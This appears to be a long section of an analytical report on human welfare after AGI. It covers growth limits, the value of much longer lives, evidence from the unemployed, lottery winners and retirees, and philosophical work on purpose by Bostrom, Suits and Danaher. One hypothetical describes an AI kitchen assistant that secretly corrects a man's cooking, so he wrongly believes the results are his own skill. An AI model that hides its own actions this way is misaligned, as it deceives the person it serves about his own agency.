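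The comparison is between whole countries, which also differ in religion, family size, language and much else. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that the relationship between national income and sense of purpose disappears once they account for how religious people are. What this implies depends on why rich countries are less religious. If the reasons have nothing to do with income, then income isn't to blame for the weaker sense of purpose. But if getting richer weakens religion, which in turn weakens people's sense of purpose, then adjusting for religion hides part of the harm that income does. We can't tell from country averages which explanation is right.

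The cross-country figures also can't show what happens when a particular person gets richer. In Japanese government data from 2024, people with higher incomes reported slightly more *ikigai*, roughly the sense that life is worth living. Volunteering and taking part in the community mattered much more. The cross-country figures do rule out the idea that people need a high income to find their lives meaningful. They also give no reason to expect that abundance would make up for a loss of purpose from other causes.

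### What stays scarce

AI won't create more land or natural resources, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, adds natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, some aspects of governance and "the human touch". He puts the chance at about one in three that some good in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before growth exceeds ten times its present rate.

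Status stays scarce because it is positional, but people can reduce the competition for it by caring about different rankings. A mediocre earner may be the best goalkeeper in town. Attention is limited by waking hours. A singer can hold the attention of a million people at once, but in private conversation each hour of attention takes an hour of someone else's time.

Companionship is a more hopeful case, because people who stopped working would have more time for it, but wealth doesn't guarantee it. According to Stevenson, the time Americans spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, and most of the fall came before the pandemic. Jones thinks people in a rich future may choose to value art, music and sport that involve other people, in which case human performers would stay in demand even if machines performed better.

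How much these goods reduce the value of abundance depends on whether other goods can replace them. Suppose they account for a fifth of what people get from consumption, and AGI provides 100 times as much of everything else. If people substitute fairly easily, with fixed spending shares, the result is equivalent to 40 times today's consumption (100^0.8). With γ at 1, a year is then 61% better instead of 77%. If the other goods are poor substitutes, so that no amount of furniture makes up for a lack of friends, the right average may be closer to 1/(0.8/100 + 0.2), which is only 4.8 times today's consumption and makes a year 26% better (own arithmetic).

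### Weak links and the speed of growth

The same arithmetic applies to production, which is why Jones expects "weak links" to delay the gains from AI. Computers invert matrices quickly, for example, but someone has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist describes one of his illustrative calculations, in which cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs and AI replaces all of it, but total output rises by only 19%.

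*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models growth in an economy where every task is essential, so output can never exceed what the scarcest task, or weak link, allows. Automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation, but growth doesn't explode until machines take over the last weak links. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite in the model, but not until around 2060.

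The slow scenario would add little to calculated welfare. Even if growth jumped from 2% to 2.5% immediately, people in 2075 would be about 27% richer than without AI, and if γ is 1, a year of their lives would be only about 3% better (own arithmetic). However, the paper is preliminary, and its estimates of past automation rest on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research, a measurement Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic".

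Trammell thinks machines will probably become able to do everything, including building more machines, in which case growth could be many thousands of times faster than now. But his median forecast is a peak of about ten times today's rate. At 10% growth, income would rise a hundredfold in 48 years, so a person of 30 could live to see it. At 2.5%, the same rise would take 187 years (own arithmetic), which someone who does not age could also live to see.

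### Why rich societies prefer years to goods

Hall and Jones ask what people should buy as they get richer: "a third car, yet another television, more clothing—or an extra year of life?" In their basic model, the value of a life is the number of years multiplied by the value of each year, so a 1% longer life always adds 1%. At today's average consumption, 1% more consumption adds about 0.17%. At ten times that level, with γ at 2, it adds only about 0.014%. A 1% longer life is therefore worth about six times as much as 1% more consumption today, and almost seventy times as much at the higher level (own arithmetic).

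Hall and Jones show that the preference for extra years still grows with income if each year adds less value than the last in the way Bostrom's curve assumes. With his exponent of 0.74, making a life of any length 1% longer would add 0.74% to its value, far more than 1% extra consumption would add.

For a person with 40 years left, infinite consumption is worth as much as six years and eight months of extra life at today's standard of living if γ = 2. A hundredfold increase in consumption is worth about 31 extra years if γ = 1. Both gains are small next to the 1,360 extra years that an end to ageing would bring. Since total welfare is the number of years multiplied by their quality, 1,400 years at 100 times today's consumption would be worth 41 times as much as 40 years at today's consumption if γ = 2, and 62 times as much if γ = 1, compared with 35 times for the longer life alone (own arithmetic).

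If people prefer extra years of life to extra consumption, they should spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer. Americans did this between 1950 and 2000, when health rose from 5.2% to 15.4% of total spending. Hall and Jones projected that the optimal share would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century. But Coey (2026) notes that the actual share has risen only from about 16% in 2007 to about 18% now.

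That slow rise doesn't refute the preference, because there may have been few extra years of life to buy. Hall and Jones estimate that in 2000, saving a year of life cost about $39,000 for people in their early fifties and $379,000 for those in their early nineties. Coey suggests that AI could make it possible to buy a much longer life, though at great expense, and that health would then take a large and growing share of income. If the treatments were cheap, people would get the extra years and still have nearly all their money for other things.

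## What happens to people who do not have to work

Greater wealth would improve each year of life, but people who stop working might lose things that money does not replace. No society has ever stopped working, so the best evidence comes from groups who already don't work or don't need to. Chan and colleagues compare unemployed people, lottery winners, retirees, spouses who live on a partner's income, and citizens of the Gulf states. Some of these groups do well and others badly, so not working can't affect everyone's welfare in the same way.

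### Unemployment: low satisfaction, ordinary mood

Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Participants used the Day Reconstruction Method to rate their feelings through the previous day, and also rated their life as a whole. On average, the employed rated their lives 7.1 out of 10 and the unemployed 4.6. But their average mood over the day, measured as the strength of good feelings minus the strength of bad ones, was almost identical, at 4.23 for the employed and 4.24 for the unemployed.

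Two effects on the average mood of the unemployed cancelled out. They felt worse than the employed during most activities, including meals and television, which would have lowered their average by 0.45 if they had spent their days as the employed did. But they spent no time at work, which employees ranked among the least pleasant parts of the day, and they socialised for nearly twice as long. Spending their time differently raised their average by 0.46. On Sundays, when most employees were also free, the employed were in a better mood than the unemployed.

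If the unemployed felt worse only because they had less money and lower status than people with jobs, people in a rich society where nobody worked might have the extra free time without the sadness. Their average mood would then be about 4.7, roughly half a point above that of the employees in the survey (own arithmetic). This estimate is optimistic, since people may enjoy a free evening partly because it follows a day at work.

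An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology attributes the split between mood and life satisfaction to the fact that most unemployed people can enjoy an ordinary day but remember that they have no job when asked to judge their lives. *Time use, unemployment, and well-being*, which uses a British national survey, also found much lower life satisfaction among the unemployed, although people with jobs rated work as one of the things they enjoyed least.

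Unemployment does not explain the whole 2.5-point gap in the German survey. The employees had more than three times the household income, and 55% had degrees, compared with 14% of the unemployed. Only about 15% of the unemployed people approached took part, and those in the worst mood may have declined. But according to Chan and colleagues, studies that follow the same people over time also find that losing a job lowers life satisfaction, by more than the lost income can explain. Researchers disagree about how long this effect lasts. A US study found no lasting effect once people were back in work, while a German study using the same methods found one that lasted at least five years.

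### Job loss and early death

Plant closures are a good way to study the effect of unemployment on health, because everyone loses their job, however healthy they are. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) compared 33,070 Danish men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002 with similar men whose workplaces stayed open. The men who lost their jobs were 84% more likely to die in the year it happened, 36% more likely over the first four years, and 10% more likely over 20 years. Chan and colleagues, using the version of the paper published in 2012, give 79% for the first year and 11% for 20 years.

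The men who lost their jobs died more often of heart and circulatory disease and had more suicide attempts, traffic accidents and alcohol-related illness, but no more cancer. The study covered only men who had held steady full-time jobs, so the results may not apply to women or casual workers. Denmark's generous welfare state evidently did not prevent the deaths.

These percentages sound more alarming than the numbers of deaths because few working-age men die in any year. *In Sickness and in Health* (2020) reports 115 extra deaths over two decades for every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, and 40% of those extra deaths were among the men's partners. The effect seems to be larger among older workers. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, which uses Dutch data, reports that older men whose firms closed were 0.6 percentage points more likely to die within five years, or 60 extra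 deaths per 10,000 men.

Sullivan and von Wachter's *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) found that long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania still had a yearly risk of death 10% to 15% above normal twenty years after losing their jobs. If that increase lasted indefinitely, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose one to one and a half years of life.

The same increase would shorten lives by far more years in a world without ageing. A permanent 10% rise in a yearly death risk of 0.07% would cut life expectancy from 1,400 years to about 1,270 (own arithmetic). Medicine might eliminate the heart disease, but people who did not age would still die from accidents and suicide. The effect on suicide in Denmark was clear only in the first few years, though, so assuming a permanent rise is pessimistic.

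### Lottery winners and guaranteed incomes

Lottery winners are closer than unemployed people to the future that optimists about AGI have in mind, because winners can choose whether to go on working, while unemployed people want a job and can't get one. In several American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85% to 89% of winners kept working. Furaker and Hedenus (2009), in *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, found that fewer than 12% of Swedish winners quit. About 24% took unpaid full-time leave at some point and 16% cut their hours, while 62% made none of these changes.

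Many of these winners could not have afforded to stop working for good. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in today's money. In H. Roy Kaplan's 1987 analysis of a survey of 576 American winners, a quarter of those who won a million dollars or more stopped working, but nobody who won less than $50,000 did.

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) used Swedish tax records to measure how much less lottery winners earned after winning. A prize of about $140,000 reduced a winner's earnings over the next ten years by about half a year's income, mostly because they worked fewer hours. At that rate, it would take a prize of about $2.8 million for someone to give up all their earnings for a decade (own arithmetic), far more than most winners received. The best evidence that people want more from work than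 pay is an American study in which those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, although a few huge jackpots could account for that average.

The lasting gain in satisfaction among Swedish lottery winners was small. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and found that each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations. The effect on mental health was too small to distinguish from zero. If a standard deviation is about two points on the 0 to 10 scale, a million dollars would add about 0.7 points (own arithmetic), less than a third of the gap between the employed and the unemployed in Germany. Most winners keep working, so the study can't show how satisfied they would be with the money and no job.

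Guaranteed-income trials are weak evidence about a lifetime without work because they usually pay too little to replace a wage, and only for a limited time. In the American trial described earlier, which paid $1,000 a month for three years, Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked only one to two hours a week less than the control group. Few people would leave a career for a temporary income of that size. Chan and colleagues exclude such trials from their review because most participants still work or need to.

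### Chosen and forced retirement

Retirees live without work for years, and most do well. In a 2007 study by Mo Wang, which Chan and colleagues describe, about 70% of retirees had much the same well-being after retiring as before. Around 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5% improved, often because they had left stressful jobs. Wang found no group whose well-being fell permanently.

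The 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they had no choice about retiring do much worse than those who chose to retire. They often left work because of poor health, a layoff or a relative who needed care. Across several countries, their physical and mental health is worse even after researchers adjust for differences in health and income. Chan and colleagues compare the fall in their well-being to the effect of unemployment.

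Wang found no lasting decline, which is hard to explain if so many people retire unwillingly. Most of them may recover within a few years, or the worst affected may have died too soon to be counted, because the study included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring.

Retirement may also harm people in ways they don't notice when they rate their lives. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different retirement rules and found that early retirement causes a significant loss of cognitive ability. People's sense of purpose also falls slightly on average after retirement, though it often rises among those who leave physically demanding jobs in which they had little say. A roofer and a surgeon might therefore experience a world without work quite differently.

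### Living on someone else's income

Choice also matters for mothers who do not have paid work. Lucia Ciciolla and colleagues found that mothers' well-being depended most on whether their situation matched what they wanted. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with mothers who worked mainly because they needed the money and would rather have been at home.

People who don't need to earn money can still lose power over their lives. Having a job makes it easier for women to leave unhappy marriages but does not make satisfied wives more likely to leave. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because many of the women had spent years out of paid work raising children. After AGI, whole populations could be in a similar position, living on payments from a government or a few companies with no realistic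 way to replace that income.

Citizens of the Gulf states have already experienced this kind of dependence. In 2001 most Gulf governments employed more than 60% of their national workforce, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees, probably partly because they have higher pay, more job security and lighter workloads. But these people have jobs, so their satisfaction is evidence for undemanding work with good status, not for a life without work.

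Their comfort also depended on oil. After prices crashed in 2014, governments cut subsidies on necessities and often repressed citizens who objected. A satisfaction survey taken before the crash would not have shown how little control people had over the source of their income.

### Jahoda's hidden benefits and Fryer's reply

The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that work gives people five benefits besides pay, mostly without anyone intending it:

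- a structure for their time
- contact with other people
- status and identity
- regular activity
- a share in purposes larger than their own

Marie Jahoda argued that unemployment harms people mainly because they lose the benefits of work other than pay. David Fryer replied in 1986 that the loss of income causes most of the harm, because people who are short of money can't plan ahead or control their lives. If Fryer is right, a secure and generous income would prevent most of the harm, but if Jahoda is right, people would also need something to replace the other benefits.

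Both accounts seem to be partly right. Creed and Macintyre tested them on unemployed people in Australia and found that financial strain was the best predictor of well-being. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The researchers surveyed people only once, however, so they could not tell cause from effect. Depression, for example, may make someone feel that her days have no structure.

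Comparisons between countries support Fryer's point about money. Plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Savings protected people in the United States but made no clear difference in Europe. More generous unemployment benefits also reduce the effect of job loss on suicide. But Americans and Europeans also have different attitudes to work, so safety nets may not explain the whole difference in depression.

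Unemployed people feel better when they reach retirement age and nobody expects them to have a job any more, and money alone does not easily explain why. In one European study, depression fell by 23% once people passed the age at which they could retire early, though they received no significant increase in government payments and were no more socially active. Fryer could still reply that a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit and does not require anyone to apply for jobs. Unemployed people in Knabe and colleagues' survey liked looking for work less than any other activity, so being able to stop might well improve their lives even if nobody's opinion of them changed.

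### An hour or two a week

An hour or two of volunteering a week may replace some of the benefits of work. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which older people who volunteered for one hour a week were better off, with little further gain beyond two hours. Volunteering can improve life satisfaction, sense of purpose, and physical and cognitive health. The benefits are greater when people do a variety of activities and feel appreciated.

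People with hobbies also tend to have better mental health and less physical and cognitive decline, especially if the hobbies involve exercise. Caring for others has more mixed effects. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, but those who are the main carers often suffer from the strain.

This evidence is too weak to conclude that two hours of volunteering a week can replace a 40-hour job. Healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer, which could explain part of the difference. Most participants had also already had a career, and someone who has never worked might need more than two hours a week to develop an identity and a circle of friends.

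Free time alone does not lead people to volunteer. In the German survey, 11.5% of the unemployed did voluntary work at least once a month, compared with 16.7% of the employed, who had much less time for it. The unemployed watched about an hour more television a day. A society without work would therefore probably need to invite people into organised activities.

### What would change if everyone stopped

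In all of these studies, most other working-age adults still worked, society still needed human labour, and people expected adults to have jobs. In a recent US poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% said people need a job to have purpose and dignity. Findings that depend on these conditions might not hold if everyone stopped working at once.

The stigma of having no job would probably shrink the most. A meta-analysis of 29 studies found that unemployment harms well-being more in countries where the expectation to work is stronger. In Britain, people suffer less from unemployment if their partner or many people in their region are also out of work. But norms could take years to change, and people who had built their identity around a career might suffer until then.

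The Danish study suggests that some harms of unemployment would remain even if it were common. Job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high, so being out of work alongside many others may protect people's self-respect without protecting their health. But towns with high unemployment today are also poorer, and people who lose their jobs there have less chance of finding another. A secure income for everyone would remove the poverty but would not make jobs easier to find.

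Having a choice about whether to work would probably still matter, because it matters to groups as different as retirees and young mothers. Even people who were glad to stop working might resent being unable to go back. Depending on someone else's money would probably become more dangerous, since workers who are no longer needed can't strike. People's daily mood probably wouldn't suffer, because it depends largely on how they spend their time.

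The behaviour of lottery winners is a poorer guide to life after AGI, because winners who keep their jobs still have colleagues and customers who need them. They might feel differently about jobs that existed only to keep them busy. The benefits of volunteering could shrink for the same reason if people feel appreciated only when their help is needed.

Testing these guesses would require a trial covering whole communities, because paying scattered individuals leaves everyone around them at work. Researchers could pay every adult in some randomly chosen towns enough to live on for at least ten years, and pay the same amount to scattered individuals elsewhere. They would then compare people in both groups who lost their jobs when a workplace closed. If stigma causes most of the harm, people in the towns where everyone was paid should do much better than the scattered recipients. If people mainly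 miss the structure and shared purpose of work, both groups should do badly. If Fryer is right, both should do fairly well. Even this trial would not reproduce a world where human labour had no economic use, because the towns would still rely on workers elsewhere.

Until better evidence exists, a range is the safest estimate of life satisfaction in a future without work. A central assumption of no change fits what most retirees report, provided people have a secure income and a real choice about how to live. The German figure of 4.6 is a reasonable low estimate for a future in which people lose their work unwillingly and depend on payments that someone else can withdraw. If the neutral level is 2, a fall from 7.1 to 4.6 would roughly halve the value of each year. Even then, 1,400 years would be worth about 18 times as much as 40 years at 7.1 (own arithmetic).

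## Purpose when machines do everything better

Retired people today can still be useful when they want to be. A retired teacher who helps a neighbour's child with reading knows that the child reads better because of her. If machines taught better than any person, the child might learn more without her help.

The economist John Maynard Keynes worried about an easier version of this problem. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that people in the more advanced countries would be four to eight times richer within a hundred years, which required growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year (own arithmetic). Once they no longer had to struggle for a living, they would face what he called humanity's permanent problem, how to live well. He feared a general "nervous breakdown", because people had spent countless generations learning to strive and had little practice at enjoying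 themselves. As evidence, he pointed to the rich of his own day who had a private income and no duties or ties. He thought most of them had failed disastrously at leisure.

Keynes had no data, and most of the retirees in the previous section did much better than his idle rich. His remedy was to share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or fifteen hours a week, which he thought would satisfy most people's need to work. That hasn't happened, and in an interview in Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom points out that people have used most of their productivity gains to buy more things rather than to work less. The remedy also depends on some work still needing people.

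### Losing every practical reason to act

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" future, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Matthew Hammerton's review (2024), also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work, but people still have practical reasons to do other things, such as exercising to stay fit or studying to learn. In *deep redundancy*, those reasons disappear too. For example, tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and AI could edit new knowledge directly into their brains.

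Bostrom regards shallow redundancy as the lesser problem. He proposes a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy would affect many of those activities as well. The writer Calum Chace, reviewing the book, lists shopping, gardening and collecting antiques among the pastimes that could come to feel pointless. An AI that knew someone's tastes well enough could even choose their hobbies and holidays better than they could.

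Parenting is an uncomfortable example. Bostrom, quoted by Cuthbertson, writes that parents might be "slightly harming" their child whenever they "indulged in some DIY parenting". A parent's wish to be needed would then conflict with the child's interests. But the claim assumes that children don't benefit from being raised by a particular person. If a girl is better off because her own father chose to spend time with her, even a highly skilled machine can't provide that benefit.

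Chace doubts that the world will ever run out of problems, since solving one has so far revealed several more. But new problems would not make people useful again if machines were also better at solving them.

People would still have their goals under deep redundancy. A nurse who wants her patients to recover gets what she wants when a machine cures them, and loses only her part in it. Keynes mocked the "purposive" man who acts only for later results, and who loves his cat's kittens, and then their kittens, instead of the cat. If every action were worthwhile only for the sake of something else, nothing would be worthwhile. The disagreement is therefore about how much it matters to bring about a good result yourself when it would happen anyway.

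### What Bostrom thinks would remain

Bostrom is fairly optimistic about life after deep redundancy. His "five rings of defence" against futility are pleasure, rich experience, activity for its own sake, purposes that people adopt, and social and cultural ties.

Pleasure would be the easiest to supply. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* imagines technology giving a woman walking in the woods at sunrise the joy she felt when her first child was born, which should fully satisfy a hedonist. But Bostrom also discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has rewired his brain to take great joy in carving chair legs and has made hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, yet few people would want his life for someone they loved.

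Rich experience avoids some of this problem because the things people attend to can be worth their attention. With enhanced abilities, someone could spend decades reading great novels with more insight than any living critic. Scholars already spend their lives this way, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and few people call those lives meaningless. Bostrom also includes quieter pleasures, such as a cup of tea, that may stay just as good however often people repeat them. But some people would want to do more than appreciate things.

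Whether people would still have reason to do something that technology had made unnecessary depends on why they do it. If a brain edit could give a woman the ability to play the piano overnight, she would no longer need to practise to learn it, but she would still have a reason to practise if she liked it. Most people's motives are mixed, so they would probably continue with many activities but get less out of some of them.

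Purposes that people adopt for themselves can still matter to them when there is an easier way to achieve the same result. Climbers still see a point in climbing Everest even though a helicopter could take them up. People who want to make a difference to someone else are harder to satisfy. Astral Codex Ten describes an arrangement in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save. The reviewer finds this gimmicky, and the need does seem to be created just so that someone can meet it.

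Social and cultural ties are the most robust of the five because they often require a particular person. Parents value a child's drawing because their child drew it, so a better picture from a machine is no substitute. If a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a robot can't do that for them, nor can it fast on Yom Kippur in someone's place. But family life alone might not fill a very long life. Bringing up a child for 18 years takes over a fifth of an 80-year life but only 1.3% of a 1,400-year one (own arithmetic).

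Bostrom suggests that these goods might make up for a loss of meaning, but Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not explain how to weigh one against the other. Bostrom discusses a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz on which a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which deep redundancy would make impossible. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good should not be enough. This is persuasive for art and friendship, but the nurse wanted to help her patients, which is different from admiring their recovery.

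A loss of purpose would have to lower satisfaction almost to the neutral level to cancel the benefit of a much longer life. If the neutral level is 2 and baseline satisfaction is 7, people who live 35 times as long are worse off overall only if their satisfaction averages less than 2.14. If the longer life counts for only 14 times as much, the threshold is 2.36 (own arithmetic). A world without purpose could therefore easily be better than the baseline and still fall far short of the best attainable. The calculation assumes that people's satisfaction ratings would reflect the loss.

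People might not miss purpose much. In a 2024 review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Bayesian Investor notes that Bostrom's question about purpose comes from rich Western societies and that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. If people learned to live without purpose over a long life, an assessor would have to judge whether they had become wiser or had merely lowered their standards.

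### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that games might be more than a consolation. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he suggested that they would make up the ideal life in a world of perfect technology. John Danaher, who has defended a similar view, sets out Suits's definition of a game in an essay for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A game has three parts:

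- a goal that makes sense apart from the game, such as getting a ball into a hole
- rules that rule out the most efficient way of reaching it, such as dropping the ball in by hand
- players who accept those rules so that they can play

Climbing Everest without a helicopter and playing chess both fit this definition. Better machines can't make such activities redundant, because people don't do them to reach the result efficiently. Even if a robot can put a golf ball in the hole at the first attempt, it can't play a round for someone else.

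Danaher draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka to explain why games might be good for people. Reaching a difficult goal by a complicated route is an achievement, and the best games require a great deal of planning and skill. Games also direct attention to the activity itself, because their goals, such as getting a ball into a hole, have little value on their own. A scientist, by contrast, may care so much about a discovery that the work is only a means to it.

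Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, argues that most people would be better off without work, but that automation also threatens life outside it. Machines could block human achievement and turn people into passive recipients of well-being. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects the idea that people should merge with machines to stay useful, because it would make them too dependent on technology and still require them to work. He prefers a "virtual utopia" of games and invented worlds, which Vector's *Automation and Utopia* says would preserve human agency and let people pursue many different ideals.

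It is not obvious what games people would play. Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), discusses a paper by Christopher Yorke that calls Suits's utopia unintelligible. Astral Codex Ten argues that a weightlifting contest would hold little suspense if a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much they would lift. If competitors had artificial bodies, the richest might buy the best one and win.

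These problems seem manageable. A prediction spoils a contest only for people who look at it. Chess players, for example, stay in suspense as long as nobody consults a computer. Artificial bodies are a harder problem, because players would have to agree on which enhancements count as cheating, and someone would have to enforce the rules.

### Whether chosen obstacles make achievement hollow

Even a good game might be a poor substitute for useful work. Hurka holds that excelling at a game is less admirable than succeeding at an equally difficult activity that does great good, and that great medical researchers therefore deserve more honour than great athletes.

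Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, give four criteria that can make this objection more precise. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, the person's own contribution, the effort and time that person put in, and how voluntary it was. The table applies these criteria to three cases; the ratings are this report's own.

| | Finding a cure today | Approving a cure that an AI found | Climbing Everest unaided |
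|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | High | High | Close to none |
| Own contribution | Large | Very small | Large |
| Effort | High | Low | High |
| Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After AGI, people would rarely find an activity that both takes hard work and produces results that matter. They could approve important results that machines had produced, or work hard for results that don't matter. Danaher and Nyholm call the loss of opportunities for meaningful effort at work an *achievement gap*. By their criteria, climbing a mountain would still be an achievement, though a lesser one than finding a cure for a disease.

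Danaher replies that curing disease is a worthy project only because people are ill. It would be perverse to keep people ill so that doctors could have more meaningful careers. This shows that the loss is worth accepting, but games might still not replace everything that doctors had lost.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes keeping useful work for people. AI would do the work people dislike, while people would still do the teaching, caregiving and research. The productivity gains from AI would pay for guaranteed jobs rather than a basic income, which might leave a "meaning vacuum". But if AI could find a cancer treatment ten years sooner, reserving research for people would let patients die who could have been saved. Artificial obstacles are much easier to defend when, as in chess, the people who choose them also bear the consequences.

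### Feeling purposeful and having a purpose

Nozick's experience machine, raised earlier as an objection to hedonism, also separates feeling purposeful from having a real purpose. Suppose one woman spends a year organising flood defences that save her village. Another floats in a tank for a year and has the same experiences. They feel equally purposeful, but only the first has saved anyone. Nozick thought that people want to do things as well as experience doing them.

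A person's feelings matter too. Danaher and Nyholm follow the philosopher Susan Wolf in holding that a meaningful life requires projects that a person cares about and that others can recognise as valuable. A woman who saved the village but was too depressed to care would meet only the second requirement. A life satisfaction survey would detect her problem but not the problem in the tank example.

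Danaher's utopia of games need not be an experience machine. Someone playing chess online knows she is playing a game, her opponent is real, and her moves help decide who wins. Astral Codex Ten raises a harder case, in which someone lives for a century as Napoleon with no memory of his earlier life. His decisions would be his own, but he would be wrong about what depended on them. Choosing this in advance makes it less objectionable, though he couldn't reconsider the choice while he believed he was Napoleon.

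People could end up with false purposes without entering an experience machine. For example, a man might cook dinner for his family every night while an AI kitchen assistant corrects his seasoning and timing without telling him. Everyone praises the food, and he believes his skill made it good. Each correction is kind, but if the assistant would have produced the same meal whatever he did, his efforts make no difference to the food, and only he believes they do.

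### Amateurs and champions

One reassuring reply is that most people have never been the best at anything. Even if being the world's best mattered in 10,000 activities, only about one person in 800,000 could be the best at one of them (own arithmetic). An amateur cellist still looks forward to playing in her quartet, though she can hear far better playing on any recording. People also keep their old friends even though funnier people exist. Astral Codex Ten similarly observes that few people now revolutionise society or pursue a great mission, and that most are just getting by.

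After a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, people went on playing chess with one another. In Go, the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in March 2016 and retired in November 2019. According to Danaher and Nyholm, he felt that he could not be at the top even if he became the number one. These cases suggest that superior machines most hurt people whose purpose is to be the best, though one champion's retirement is weak evidence.

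The political theorist Gregory Conti fears more broadly that AI will destroy the opportunities through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which discusses his worry, accepts that AI may dull lazy minds but expects it to inspire ambitious ones too. If Conti is right, the harm would begin well before anyone could reach the top of a field, because a student who never has to struggle with a proof might not discover that she loves mathematics.

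The comparison with amateurs is also incomplete, because the cellist probably has a job, a family or neighbours who need her. Her quartet shows that superior performers need not spoil a hobby, but not that she would be content with a life made up entirely of hobbies. The reply works best for people whom others still have reason to rely on.

### What an assessor could check

An assessor can't tell real purpose from a convincing imitation by satisfaction scores alone, and should also ask whether people's choices still affect anything they care about. To find out, the assessor should look at cases where people and an AI system disagree. Suppose the residents of a town reject 50 of an AI planner's proposals in a year, and 49 go ahead anyway. The residents have very little influence, even if they are delighted with the results.

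An assessor can't conclude anything from a low number of disagreements alone, since the system may have shaped what people want. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) therefore stresses *end-setting*, the ability to state and revise one's own goals instead of accepting optimised suggestions. This includes noticing when a metric has replaced the purpose it was meant to serve. The paper offers no validated scale for end-setting, but an assessor could look for cases in which people changed a system's goal after seeing what it led to.

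A second check is whether people can refuse help. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without advanced technology, where no robots would rescue a climber who fell into a crevasse. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if she changed her mind while dying, and whether the law should allow zones with no way to call for help. Machines could advise, but people would have good reason to decide these questions themselves.

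Most refusals would be less dramatic, such as cooking, travelling or learning without AI, and an assessor could measure what people lose by them. Someone who could no longer see a doctor or receive an income after turning down an AI assistant would not really be free to refuse, even if she had a formal right to. Refusing for others is a separate matter. A father who rejects treatment for his sick daughter so that he can nurse her himself is harming her for the sake of his own sense of purpose.

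According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Richard Ngo has compared a good relationship between beings of very unequal power to the one between parent and child. A sensible parent lets a child tie her own shoes even when it takes five minutes. But children grow up and take over, whereas humans might always be weaker than AI, so being able to refuse help matters more for humans than for children.

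The assessor should also find out whether others depend on each person. Time diaries could record how many hours people spend on tasks that someone else is counting on them to do, and interviews could establish whether a machine would be an acceptable replacement. A recording might be good enough to replace an alto in a choir, for example, but a robot could not replace a man visiting his sister in hospital. More hours are not always better, since full-time carers often suffer from the strain. Needs that people invent for one another's benefit should also count for less.

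AI companions could weaken this kind of dependence without anyone intending it. If most people came to prefer them to human company, everyone might report being well loved, but a person could disappear for a month before any other human noticed.

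## Whose welfare counts, and how it is added up

How good an outcome is for a whole population depends on more than the value of one long life. Some people may get far more than others, and longer lives may change how many people are ever born.

### When only some people get long lives

In the earlier example, nine people in ten stop ageing and the tenth cannot get the treatment. Suppose each of the nine has 1,400 years left, the tenth has 40, and all the years are equally good. We can compare rules for combining their welfare by working out, under each rule, how many years everyone would need in an equally good society where all had the same number left (own arithmetic).

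| Rule | The divided society is as good as everyone having |
|---|---|
| Sum or average | 1,264 years |
| Mild priority for the worse off (square root) | 1,177 years |
| Stronger priority (logarithm) | 981 years |
| Very strong priority (reciprocal) | 318 years |
| Only the worst off count | 40 years |

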